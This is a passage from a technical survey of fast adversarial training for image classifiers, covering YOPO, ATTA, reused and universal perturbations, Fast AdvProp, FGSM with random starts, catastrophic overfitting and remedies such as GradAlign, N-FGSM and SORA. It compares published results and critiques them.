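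They justify the frozen gradient with control theory. If each layer is a time step, the network is a system whose state moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t,\theta_t)$. The weights steer it at every step, but the adversary can only shift the starting point. Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that any solution to such a problem must meet. Leaving out weight regularisation, it defines for each layer a quantity called the Hamiltonian,

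$$H_t(x, q_{t+1}, \theta_t) = q_{t+1}\cdot f_t(x,\theta_t)$$

where $q_{t+1}$ is, up to scale, minus the loss gradient at the layer's output. At a solution, each layer's weights maximise that layer's Hamiltonian, and the perturbation minimises $H_0$. The only weights in $H_0$ are the first layer's. The deeper layers affect the perturbation only through $q_1$, which is $-p$ up to scale.

This condition holds at the solution, with $q_1$ at its final value. During the search, moving $\delta$ changes the activations in the deeper layers, which changes $p$, but YOPO keeps $p$ fixed until the next full pass. The theorem also assumes that layers are twice differentiable, which rules out the common ReLU activation. So the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that a frozen $p$ gives the right direction for updating $\delta$.

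The inner steps are also limited if the first layer is a plain convolution, as in many image classifiers. A convolution is linear, so $J_0$ is constant, and with $p$ frozen all $n$ steps point in the same direction. They amount to a single step $n$ times as long, followed by clipping. The direction can change between steps only if the part of the network treated as the first layer includes a nonlinearity.

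Zhang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8 and attack steps of size 2.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

Both versions of YOPO take 15 attack steps per minibatch, but the one that refreshes $p$ five times is almost five points more robust than the one that refreshes it three times. Steps that reuse $p$ are therefore a poor substitute for full passes once $p$ gets too old.

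YOPO-5-3 took less than a fifth of the time of PGD-10, but the PGD networks trained for 105 epochs and the YOPO networks for 40. An epoch took about 26 minutes with PGD-10 and 12 with YOPO-5-3, so the method made training 2.2 times faster and the shorter schedule made it another 2.6 times faster. The original timings of free adversarial training also mixed these two effects.

The frozen gradient seems to work less well with TRADES, which penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that adding up the intermediate weight gradients didn't help there, so they used only the final perturbation for the update. They reported 46.13% robust accuracy with YOPO-3-4 in less than half the usual time. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues ran the released code for this version in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), but it did not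 converge.

### Across epochs: ATTA

Zheng and colleagues asked whether the perturbation that PGD training discards would still work on the same image in the next epoch. They adversarially trained a target network and saved a copy from each of the three preceding epochs. They trained three more networks the same way from different random seeds. They then attacked the three saved copies and the three other networks, and tested the resulting images on the target.

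Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, and they transferred best from recent saved copies of the target network. The researchers calculated the ratios of error rate and loss between the source and target networks, and all of them were above 0.93 for the three saved copies. A network changes little in one epoch, so a perturbation that fooled it in the previous epoch is a good starting point for the next attack.

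Attack strength can then build up over the epochs. On CIFAR-10, perturbations carried through ten epochs, with one attack step per epoch, reached the same loss as a 12-step attack started from scratch. On MNIST, one step per epoch over 40 epochs matched a fresh 35-step attack.

The ATTA-$k$ training method builds on this. It stores one perturbation for every training image. When an image comes up, ATTA loads its perturbation, takes $k$ attack steps with the current weights, trains on the result and saves the new perturbation. This takes $k+1$ passes per minibatch, as PGD-$k$ does, but ATTA needs a much smaller $k$.

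Random cropping and flipping make it harder to reuse perturbations across epochs, because a stored perturbation rarely lines up with the new version of the image. CIFAR-10 training usually pads each 32×32 image with four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32×32 square and flips it half the time. That gives 81 positions and two orientations, so the chance of getting the same version in two consecutive epochs is 1 in 162.

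To fix this, ATTA stores the perturbation in the coordinates of the padded image. It records the crop and flip it used on the image, applies them to the stored perturbation before the attack, and reverses them afterwards. Zheng and colleagues call this inverse data augmentation and tested it with ATTA-1 on CIFAR-10.

| Cropping and flipping | Perturbation realigned | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
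| No | Not needed | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Yes | No | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.71% | 50.96% |

Realignment raises robust accuracy by more than eight points. Clean accuracy is high in the middle row because misaligned perturbations are weak, which makes training closer to ordinary training.

ATTA also fails early in training, when the weights change so fast that the previous epoch's perturbations help little. On CIFAR-10, the method therefore discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs and starts again from small random ones. TRADES introduces a third mismatch because its usual attack pushes the perturbed output away from the clean output, which itself changes as the network trains. Attacking the fixed label instead raised robust accuracy from 52.08% to 54.50%.

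The clearest evidence that reuse works comes from MNIST, where Zheng and colleagues used no cropping or flipping and never reset the perturbations. Training with one fresh attack step took 226 seconds and reached 15.82% accuracy under PGD-40. ATTA-1 took 297 seconds and reached 96.31%, about the same accuracy as PGD-40 training, which took 3,933 seconds.

On CIFAR-10, ATTA-1 took 134 minutes to train and PGD-10 took 2,027, about 15 times as long. Reuse explains only part of this gap. PGD-1, which runs the same number of passes per minibatch as ATTA-1, took 435 minutes, and ATTA-10 was about three times as fast as PGD-10 with the same number of attack steps. A factor of about three must therefore come from something else, most likely ATTA's 40-epoch schedule, which leaves a factor of about five for reuse. The schedule may also explain some of ATTA-10's lead over PGD-10 in robust accuracy (54.33%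 against 47.07%), since long PGD training suffers from robust overfitting.

In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) similarly spread the steps of an iterative attack over consecutive epochs, one step in each. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time by up to 76% compared with iterative methods and reduced test accuracy by less than 3.78%.

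### Prior-guided initialisation

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, turned to reuse to solve a different problem, the sudden loss of robustness during training. In their CIFAR-10 runs, FGSM training lost its robustness after about 20 epochs and FGSM with a random start after about 70, while PGD-2 training kept it for all 110 epochs. PGD-2 is FGSM that starts from a one-step adversarial perturbation, so they looked for a similar start that would not take an extra pass.

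Their method, FGSM-PGI, takes its start from past perturbations. One version uses those from the previous minibatch, which belong to unrelated images. Another uses the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and a third adds momentum over all previous epochs. The method also adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta_{\text{adv}})-f(x+\delta_{\text{start}})\big\|_2^2, \qquad \lambda=10$$

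which keeps the network's outputs $f$ similar at the starting perturbation and at the one FGSM produces from it. The penalty raised training time from 51 to 73 minutes, because the network also has to process the starting images. PGD training took 265 minutes and reached 48.68% under AutoAttack.

The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 at its best epoch, with and without the penalty.

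| Starting perturbation | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| Previous minibatch | 43.30% | 47.47% |
| Same image, previous epoch | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| Same image, momentum | 43.99% | 49.00% |

Without the penalty, the network with random starts ended a long training schedule at 0.00%, while the three that reused perturbations all stayed above 42%. This is better evidence for reuse than the earlier test by Wong and colleagues, who found random noise slightly better than the previous minibatch's perturbation. With the penalty, however, training with random starts no longer collapses, and reuse adds between 0.7 and 2.2 points. Most of the improvement over plain random-start FGSM can therefore come from the penalty alone.

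Which image's perturbation the method reuses also matters surprisingly little. Without the penalty, reusing the image's own perturbation beats reusing one from an unrelated image by only 0.09 points.

At each epoch, the momentum version computes the sign $s$ of the current gradient, updates a running sum $g \leftarrow 0.3\,g + s$, and moves the stored perturbation along $\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Each entry of $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and all earlier epochs together can contribute at most $0.3+0.09+0.027+\dots\approx0.43$ to each entry of $g$, so $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ equals $s$ unless the current gradient is exactly zero. As written, the momentum version does the same thing as the previous-epoch version, so its lead of about one point must come from chance or from details that the formulas leave out.

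### The cost of one perturbation per image

Storing the previous minibatch's perturbations takes almost no space, but storing one for every training image can take a lot. A perturbation for a colour image has three numbers per pixel, each taking four bytes at 32-bit precision, so the perturbations for $N$ images of $h \times w$ pixels take $12Nhw$ bytes.

| Dataset | Training images | Pixels | One perturbation | All perturbations |
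|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 | 12 KB | 0.6 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 64 × 64 | 49 KB | 4.9 GB |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 224 × 224 | 602 KB | 770 GB |

These are minimum figures for 32-bit storage. ATTA's padded images are 40 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, which raises the storage from 0.6 GB to 0.96 GB. The momentum version of FGSM-PGI keeps a second array for the running sum, which doubles the total. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured peak memory 1.14 GB higher for FGSM-PGI than for a method that shares perturbations. Storing each entry in eight bits instead of 32 would cut the ImageNet total to about 190 GB.

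On CIFAR-10, the stored perturbations fit on almost any GPU. On ImageNet, they would have to be kept in main memory or on disk, then loaded and written back for every minibatch. Zheng and colleagues did train on ImageNet, using ATTA-2 on a single GPU. In 97 hours they got 43.51% accuracy under PGD-100 at a radius of 2, about the same as free adversarial training, but clean accuracy was nearly four points lower.

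Jia and colleagues ruled out the per-image versions of their method on ImageNet because they needed too much storage, and used only the previous minibatch's perturbations. Training took 63.7 hours on eight GPUs, half as long as free adversarial training with $m=4$. At a radius of 4, the resulting model had 34.93% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 33.08% for free adversarial training.

### Across images: universal perturbations

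Sharing perturbations across images removes the storage problem. In the extreme case, all images share a single pattern, called a universal perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Training* describes one that cuts the accuracy of several ImageNet classifiers to below 20%.

Training against such a pattern takes little extra computation, because a single pass can update both the pattern and the weights. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains that one pass is enough because the pattern isn't tied to the current images, so it should hardly matter which is updated first.

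The saving comes with a weaker defence. One pattern cannot raise the loss on every image as much as separate patterns could:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Universal adversarial training minimises the left side of the inequality, and ordinary adversarial training minimises the right. A network with a low loss on the left side can still fail against an attacker who adapts the perturbation to each image. When universal perturbations are the only threat, though, the right side is a stricter objective than the defender needs. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial training defends well against them but gives up more clean accuracy than it needs to. The paper's own method minimises a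 tighter upper bound on the left side and loses less clean accuracy.

An attack on individual images can also start from a universal pattern. Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, argued that FGSM-PGI was already doing this, though it was not designed to. A stored perturbation collects gradients from many versions of an image because of cropping and flipping, so it should work on all of them. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by moving perturbations from original images to augmented copies. FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect, while those from FGSM-PGI worked about equally well on both.

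If stored perturbations can be reused across versions of an image, they might also be reusable across different images. FGSM-UAP takes an FGSM step from a shared pattern, trains on the result, and uses the same gradient to update the pattern. Pan and colleagues tried three ways of sharing: one pattern for the whole dataset, one for each class, and a pool of patterns from which a small extra network chooses based on the image's features. They kept the penalty from FGSM-PGI.

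| CIFAR-10 | Stored patterns | Storage | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 50,000 | 0.6 GB | 48.97% |
| One for all images | 1 | 12 KB | 48.67% |
| One per class | 10 | 0.12 MB | 48.77% |
| Chosen by features | 50 | 0.6 MB | 49.18% |

The storage column counts one 32-bit array per pattern. Replacing 50,000 patterns with a single one lowered the score by 0.3 points. The feature-based version did slightly better than FGSM-PGI but needs an extra forward pass to choose the pattern.

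On Tiny-ImageNet, all three versions beat FGSM-PGI by up to one percentage point. That comparison is less fair because the FGSM-PGI figures are identical to those Jia and colleagues had already published, while the new networks also used weights averaged over training, which often improves robustness by itself.

ATTA gained eight points by aligning each image's own perturbation with the image, which seems to conflict with these results. But Zheng and colleagues compared aligned perturbations with misaligned ones, and their method had no penalty term to compensate for a weak starting perturbation. Storing a perturbation for each image may well be worthwhile if it is aligned with the image. Otherwise, a shared pattern works just as well and uses almost no memory.

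### Recycled gradients and batch normalisation

Reusing gradients can also break training because of batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use. Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations to a standard mean and variance, using statistics from the current minibatch during training and running averages of those statistics at test time. An image's output during training therefore depends partly on the other images in its minibatch.

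Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, ran into this when they used recycled gradients for a different purpose. AdvProp trains on adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It sends clean and adversarial images through separate batch normalisation layers because their statistics differ. With a five-step attack, it takes seven passes per image: one for the clean image, five for the attack and one for the adversarial image.

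Fast AdvProp reduces the computation needed for adversarial training in three ways. It turns only 20% of each minibatch into adversarial examples, uses a one-step attack from random noise, and also uses the attack pass to train the weights. Each attacked image needs two passes and each clean image needs one, so the average is 1.2 passes per image. Cutting the schedule from 105 epochs to 87 brings the total number of passes back to that of ordinary training.

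In the first attempt at recycling, the loss became undefined when a single pass was used for both the attack and the weight update. An attack normally runs the network in test mode, with running averages, while weight updates use minibatch statistics. Mei and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of statistics gave inconsistent gradients, and they switched the attack to minibatch statistics.

Training then ran, but accuracy on the adversarial training images rose to 88.0%, against 73.3% on the clean ones, when adversarial images should be harder to classify. The noisy images used for the attack were in the same minibatch as the adversarial images made from them, so the network could get clues to the right answers from the shared statistics instead of from the images.

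Shuffling the adversarial images across GPUs before the second pass fixed the problem. Each GPU computes its own normalisation statistics, so an adversarial image was no longer normalised with the same images as its noisy version. The suspicious training accuracy disappeared, and validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%. Getting the same effect on a single GPU would require splitting the minibatch into groups and normalising each one separately.

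Mei and colleagues also had to make two smaller corrections. They halved the weight of attacked images in the loss because those images go through the network twice. The separate normalisation layers receive gradients from only 80% or 20% of the images, so they rescaled those gradients to make all parts of the network learn at a similar speed. With neither correction, a ResNet-50 had 76.20% accuracy on ImageNet, no better than ordinary training. Either one alone gave at most 76.35%, and both gave 76.53%.

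Fast AdvProp thus raised clean accuracy by about 0.3 points with no extra computation. Full AdvProp raised it by 0.8 points but used seven times the computation, and when Mei and colleagues shortened its schedule to use only as much computation as ordinary training, its accuracy fell to 66.8%. Fast AdvProp helped more on ImageNet-C, a set of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, reducing the error score from 58.5 to 56.4.

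## One-step training and how to prevent its collapse

The main alternative to reusing perturbations is a single FGSM step from random noise. Wong and colleagues proposed it because they doubted that free adversarial training needed to carry perturbations over from the previous minibatch. It takes only two passes per minibatch, and many later fast methods build on it. But a model trained this way can lose all its robustness within a single epoch, and researchers still disagree about why.

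### FGSM from a random start

The method handles each minibatch as follows:

1. Draw every entry of $\delta$ at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Run a pass on $x+\delta$ and take one step, $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y))\big)$.
3. Run a second pass on the new $x+\delta$ and update the weights.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the step size $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8, raising the step from 8 to 10 improved robust accuracy by two points, to 46.06%, but with a step of 16 it fell to 0.00%. Wong and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$. An older method, R+FGSM, also used random noise, but with a narrower range of starting points and half the step. Over ten runs on MNIST, its robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, while the new version averaged 86.21% with a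 standard deviation of less than one point.

To check that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues used a solver that computes the exact worst case for small networks. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the solver proved that no perturbation within a radius of 0.1 could fool the FGSM-trained network on 96.8% of test digits, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained network.

On CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and 6.34 minutes, 106 times faster than the original code for free adversarial training. Most of this speedup came from the fast schedule, lower precision and a smaller network, which also made free adversarial training 39 times faster. The remaining factor of 2.75 came from the method itself, which used 30 passes per image instead of 80. Over 30 epochs, random-start FGSM reached 46.06% robust and 83.81% clean accuracy in 12 minutes. Its robust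 accuracy was still more than four points below that of PGD-7 on a fast schedule.

On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12 hours, less than a quarter of the time free adversarial training needed. At a radius of 2, robust accuracy was about the same, at 43.43%, and clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. The FGSM run also used mixed precision, and smaller images in its early epochs. Mixed precision alone cut training time by 17% for FGSM and 26% for free adversarial training. When both methods used the fast schedule and the same amount of computation at a radius of 4, FGSM had 30.18% robust accuracy, about three points more than free adversarial training, for which the schedule had not been tuned.

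### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named the collapse catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. The collapse happens earlier at larger radii. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), it came at epoch 23 with a radius of 8 and at epoch 10 with a radius of 16.

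Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone monitoring only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would therefore think that training had suddenly improved.

Unlike robust overfitting, the collapse is sudden and destroys robustness on the training images too. Longer training makes it more likely. Random-start FGSM did not collapse in Wong and colleagues' 30 epochs of training, but it did in the longer runs of Jia and colleagues.

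### Detecting the collapse during a run

The collapse also affects training images, so one minibatch of them is enough to detect it. Wong and colleagues attack one with PGD-5 at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. With minibatches of 128, an epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 takes about 780 passes, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation.

The attack used to detect collapse must not be too weak. During one of Pan's collapses, accuracy under three PGD steps of size 2 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Pan instead runs PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. In 600 epochs of healthy training with Pan's own method, accuracy on this test never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best. In the first bad epoch of every collapse, it fell at least 9.6 points below. An alarm set at a drop of 8 points therefore separated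 collapses from healthy training, though other methods may need a different threshold.

There is also an earlier warning that costs almost nothing. *SORA* introduces PertAlign, the cosine similarity between two input gradients:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta+\delta,y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the random start and $\delta$ is the step that follows. The attack pass already computes the first gradient. The weight-update pass computes the second if backpropagation continues through the first layer to the input, as in free adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

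Stopping training at the alarm saves only part of the robustness. With plain FGSM, Wong and colleagues recovered a network with 38.86% robust and 71.14% clean accuracy, compared with 46.06% and 83.81% for a random-start run that never collapsed. The alarms can also miss a failure. One of Pan's runs had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images and well-aligned gradients until the end, but only 25.6% accuracy under PGD-50 on the test set. The finished network therefore still needs testing with a strong attack on test images not used to select it.

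### Loss of local linearity

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The noise $\eta$ is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. An alignment of one means that gradients point the same way throughout the region, and zero means that they are unrelated. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. FGSM then stopped finding harmful perturbations, so the network was no longer training on a real attack.

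An experiment on a very small network gives some evidence of what causes the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in deep networks.

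Andriushchenko and Flammarion also offer a different reason why random starts help. Wong and colleagues thought the noise exposed the network to more varied perturbations, since FGSM from zero changes every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on PGD-10 perturbations with every entry forced to $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10, so the lack of variety did no harm there.

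They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation smaller, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. The root-mean-square size of an entry is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With a radius of 8 and the recommended step of 10, this is 7.1. With a step of 16, it is 8, the same as for plain FGSM, and training collapses in both cases. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 36.35% robust accuracy with the full step of 8 and 45.35% with a step of 7, almost the same as the 45.60% that random-start FGSM reached.

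One ImageNet result does not fit this pattern. At a radius of 6, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM, which uses larger perturbations, kept 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

*SORA* also uses variety to prevent collapse, by randomly varying the step size. Its researchers attacked a collapsed network along the FGSM direction with steps of different sizes. Accuracy was high at some sizes, such as 6, and dropped sharply at others, such as 2. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to classify images correctly at the distance where it trains, but not at distances in between. However, their ablation gives only weak support for variety as the remedy. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, removing the random variation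 lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the rule that adapts the step size to the loss lowered it to 17.23%.

### Perturbations as a clue to the label

The geometry explains why FGSM stops working as an attack but not why the network becomes so accurate on FGSM images. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting* suggests that the network gets the correct label from the perturbation. FGSM uses that label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can contain information about it. If the network learns to use this information, the attack makes classification easier. The paper calls this self-fitting and tests it by giving images random labels and computing the perturbations from those. It concludes that label information in the perturbation comes to dominate the network's predictions.

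Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. A backdoored network behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, which then determines the output. They propose that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class, and that the network processes triggers and ordinary image content along partly separate pathways.

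To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a loss term that pushes new perturbations away from that average. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16, random-start FGSM then ended with 21.00% accuracy under PGD-50 instead of 0.00%. This supports the trigger explanation, but the penalty could have prevented the collapse for other reasons. Also, the loss term as written would not change the weights, because the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere.

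Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked at features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class $i$ they computed a vector $A_i$ of how much each feature in the last layer contributes to the network's output for that class, using adversarial images. They then added up the positive similarities between classes:

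$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\ne j}\max\Big(0,\ \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}\Big)$$

With ten classes, the maximum score is 90. Networks trained with PGD scored 25.6 at their most robust and 9.0 at the end of training, when they still had 42.5% robust accuracy. After catastrophic overfitting, the score was 2.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that the network has lost almost all its shared features and that this loss underlies the collapse. But ordinary training without an attack also gives low scores. The drop may therefore be a result of the collapse rather than its cause, since once the attack stops working, the network is in effect training on easy images.

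### Weight drift

Pan looked for the cause of the collapse in the weights. Fast training often keeps an exponential moving average of the weights alongside the current weights. When plain FGSM training collapsed, the current weights lost their robustness, while the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. This comparison requires recomputing the batch normalisation statistics for the averaged weights, which otherwise perform no better than chance.

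Pan then measured the training loss and robustness at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss, measured with a new attack at each point, changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not bring them back.

Two details weaken this conclusion. First, the training used heavily smoothed labels, which keep the loss from falling much below 1.5 even for an ideal network, while random guessing among ten classes gives 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is close to a fifth of the range between these values. Second, Pan's theory assumes that the weights wander without a consistent direction, so that averaging cancels the drift. But in plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift most closely, resetting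 the weights to their average did not rescue it. Pan attributes this to a consistent direction of drift that pulls the average along.

### Where the explanations conflict

Researchers mainly disagree about whether the collapse lowers the training loss. If the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation, its training loss should fall, and the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw is consistent with that. Pan found no lower training loss at the collapsed weights. The measurements differ in timing and labels, so they do not settle the question. Perhaps the weights first move to a region where FGSM is a poor attack, and only then does the network learn to infer labels from perturbations. No experiment has tested that order directly.

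The explanations also differ on where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues found that some weights in collapsed networks were far from the average size in their layer, and they suspect that these outliers form the pathway for triggers. Pan restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most to their earlier values, but this raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Both could be right, because Pan tested whole tensors at a radius of 8 and Zhao and colleagues studied individual weights at 16. But the single faulty filter in the four-filter network is clearly not typical.

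Loss of local linearity is the best-supported description of the collapse among these accounts, because several groups have measured it and it directly explains why FGSM fails. It doesn't explain what causes the network to lose that linearity.

### Larger noise without clipping

The cheapest remedy changes only the random start. N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), draws noise $\eta$ between $-k$ and $k$, where $k$ may be larger than $\epsilon$, and does not clip the result:

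$$\delta = \eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

This still takes two passes. The perturbations can be larger than the radius, which does not fit the view that random starts help only by making perturbations smaller. *Make Some Noise* treats the noise as data augmentation, so the attack starts from a noisy image rather than a clean one. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) instead attributes the benefit of noise added to the image to better local linearity.

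Pan reproduces results from Pan and Yao's benchmark in which N-FGSM had 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of more than five points between runs. But *SORA* reports AutoAttack accuracy of only 1.90% for N-FGSM on PathMNIST, and a search for better settings found none that worked well there without hurting results on other datasets.

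### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, directly penalises nonlinearity by adding $\lambda$ times one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. Because the penalty contains a gradient, updating the weights requires differentiating through it, and training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs without early stopping. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD-50 with ten restarts.

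| Training | Radius 8, clean | Radius 8, robust | Radius 16, clean | Radius 16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Free, $m=8$ | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
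| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign is hard to justify at a radius of 8 because PGD-2 was slightly better on both measures and takes three passes, while FGSM with GradAlign takes about as long as six. At 16, PGD-2 collapsed in some runs, and GradAlign prevented this. Under AutoAttack, FGSM with GradAlign scored 44.54% at a radius of 8 and 20.56% at 16. It did not collapse even at 32, but its clean accuracy there was 23.07%, too low to be useful.

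No remedy is needed at small radii. All the methods in the table performed about equally well up to a radius of 6 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on SVHN. On ImageNet, plain FGSM stayed robust at radii of 2, 4 and 6, and adding GradAlign did not improve it.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues at a radius of 16, by contrast, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs and ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, may explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used $\lambda=2$ at this radius and 0.2 at a radius of 8, and found that too small a value allows collapse. Anyone using GradAlign at a large radius should therefore tune $\lambda$ for that radius and check several random seeds.

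Faster versions may keep most of the benefit. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* compares the network's outputs at the two points instead of its gradients, which avoids the double differentiation. The paper reports better results than GradAlign in half the training time. It also shows that adding noise to the image can prevent the collapse without the comparison.

### Removing label information and resetting weights

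LIET, which Pan, Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent the collapse by eliminating label information, which the network could exploit if perturbations came to reveal the correct label. It reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8, about two points above N-FGSM and GradAlign. The method works well at this radius, but methods based on other explanations do about as well, so the result does not show that label information causes the collapse.

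Zhao and colleagues instead penalise weights that are much larger than the average in their layer, which needs no extra passes. At a radius of 16, this penalty raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of random-start FGSM from 0.00% to 15.70%. They also trained collapsed networks on clean images for an epoch, which restored robustness, but the collapse tended to return.

To counter collapse, Pan replaces the weights with their moving average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 falls 8 points below its best. This requires a training method that keeps the averaged weights robust, so Pan built one that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. It trains in 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 for the strongest two-pass methods and about two for PGD training. Over four runs, it averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

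Two of the four runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed when resets were allowed. But only one run triggered a reset, so the other must have avoided collapse by chance. Two runs that were identical until epoch 18 provide better evidence. The run with the alarm set at 8 points recovered and finished at 50.61%. The other, with the alarm at 10, reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94%.

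### Choosing the step size from curvature

SORA adapts the length of the attack step to the shape of the loss. Let $g$ be the input gradient at the random start, $p=\mathrm{sign}(g)$ the attack direction, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. A second-order approximation gives

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,p^\top Hp$$

If the loss curves downwards along $p$, the best step is $\|g\|_1/(-p^\top Hp)$. Computing $H$ would be far too expensive, but the change in the gradient after a step gives an estimate of $Hp$. If $g'$ is the gradient after a step of $\alpha_0$, then $g'\approx g+\alpha_0Hp$, and the best step becomes

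$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}, \qquad v=\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

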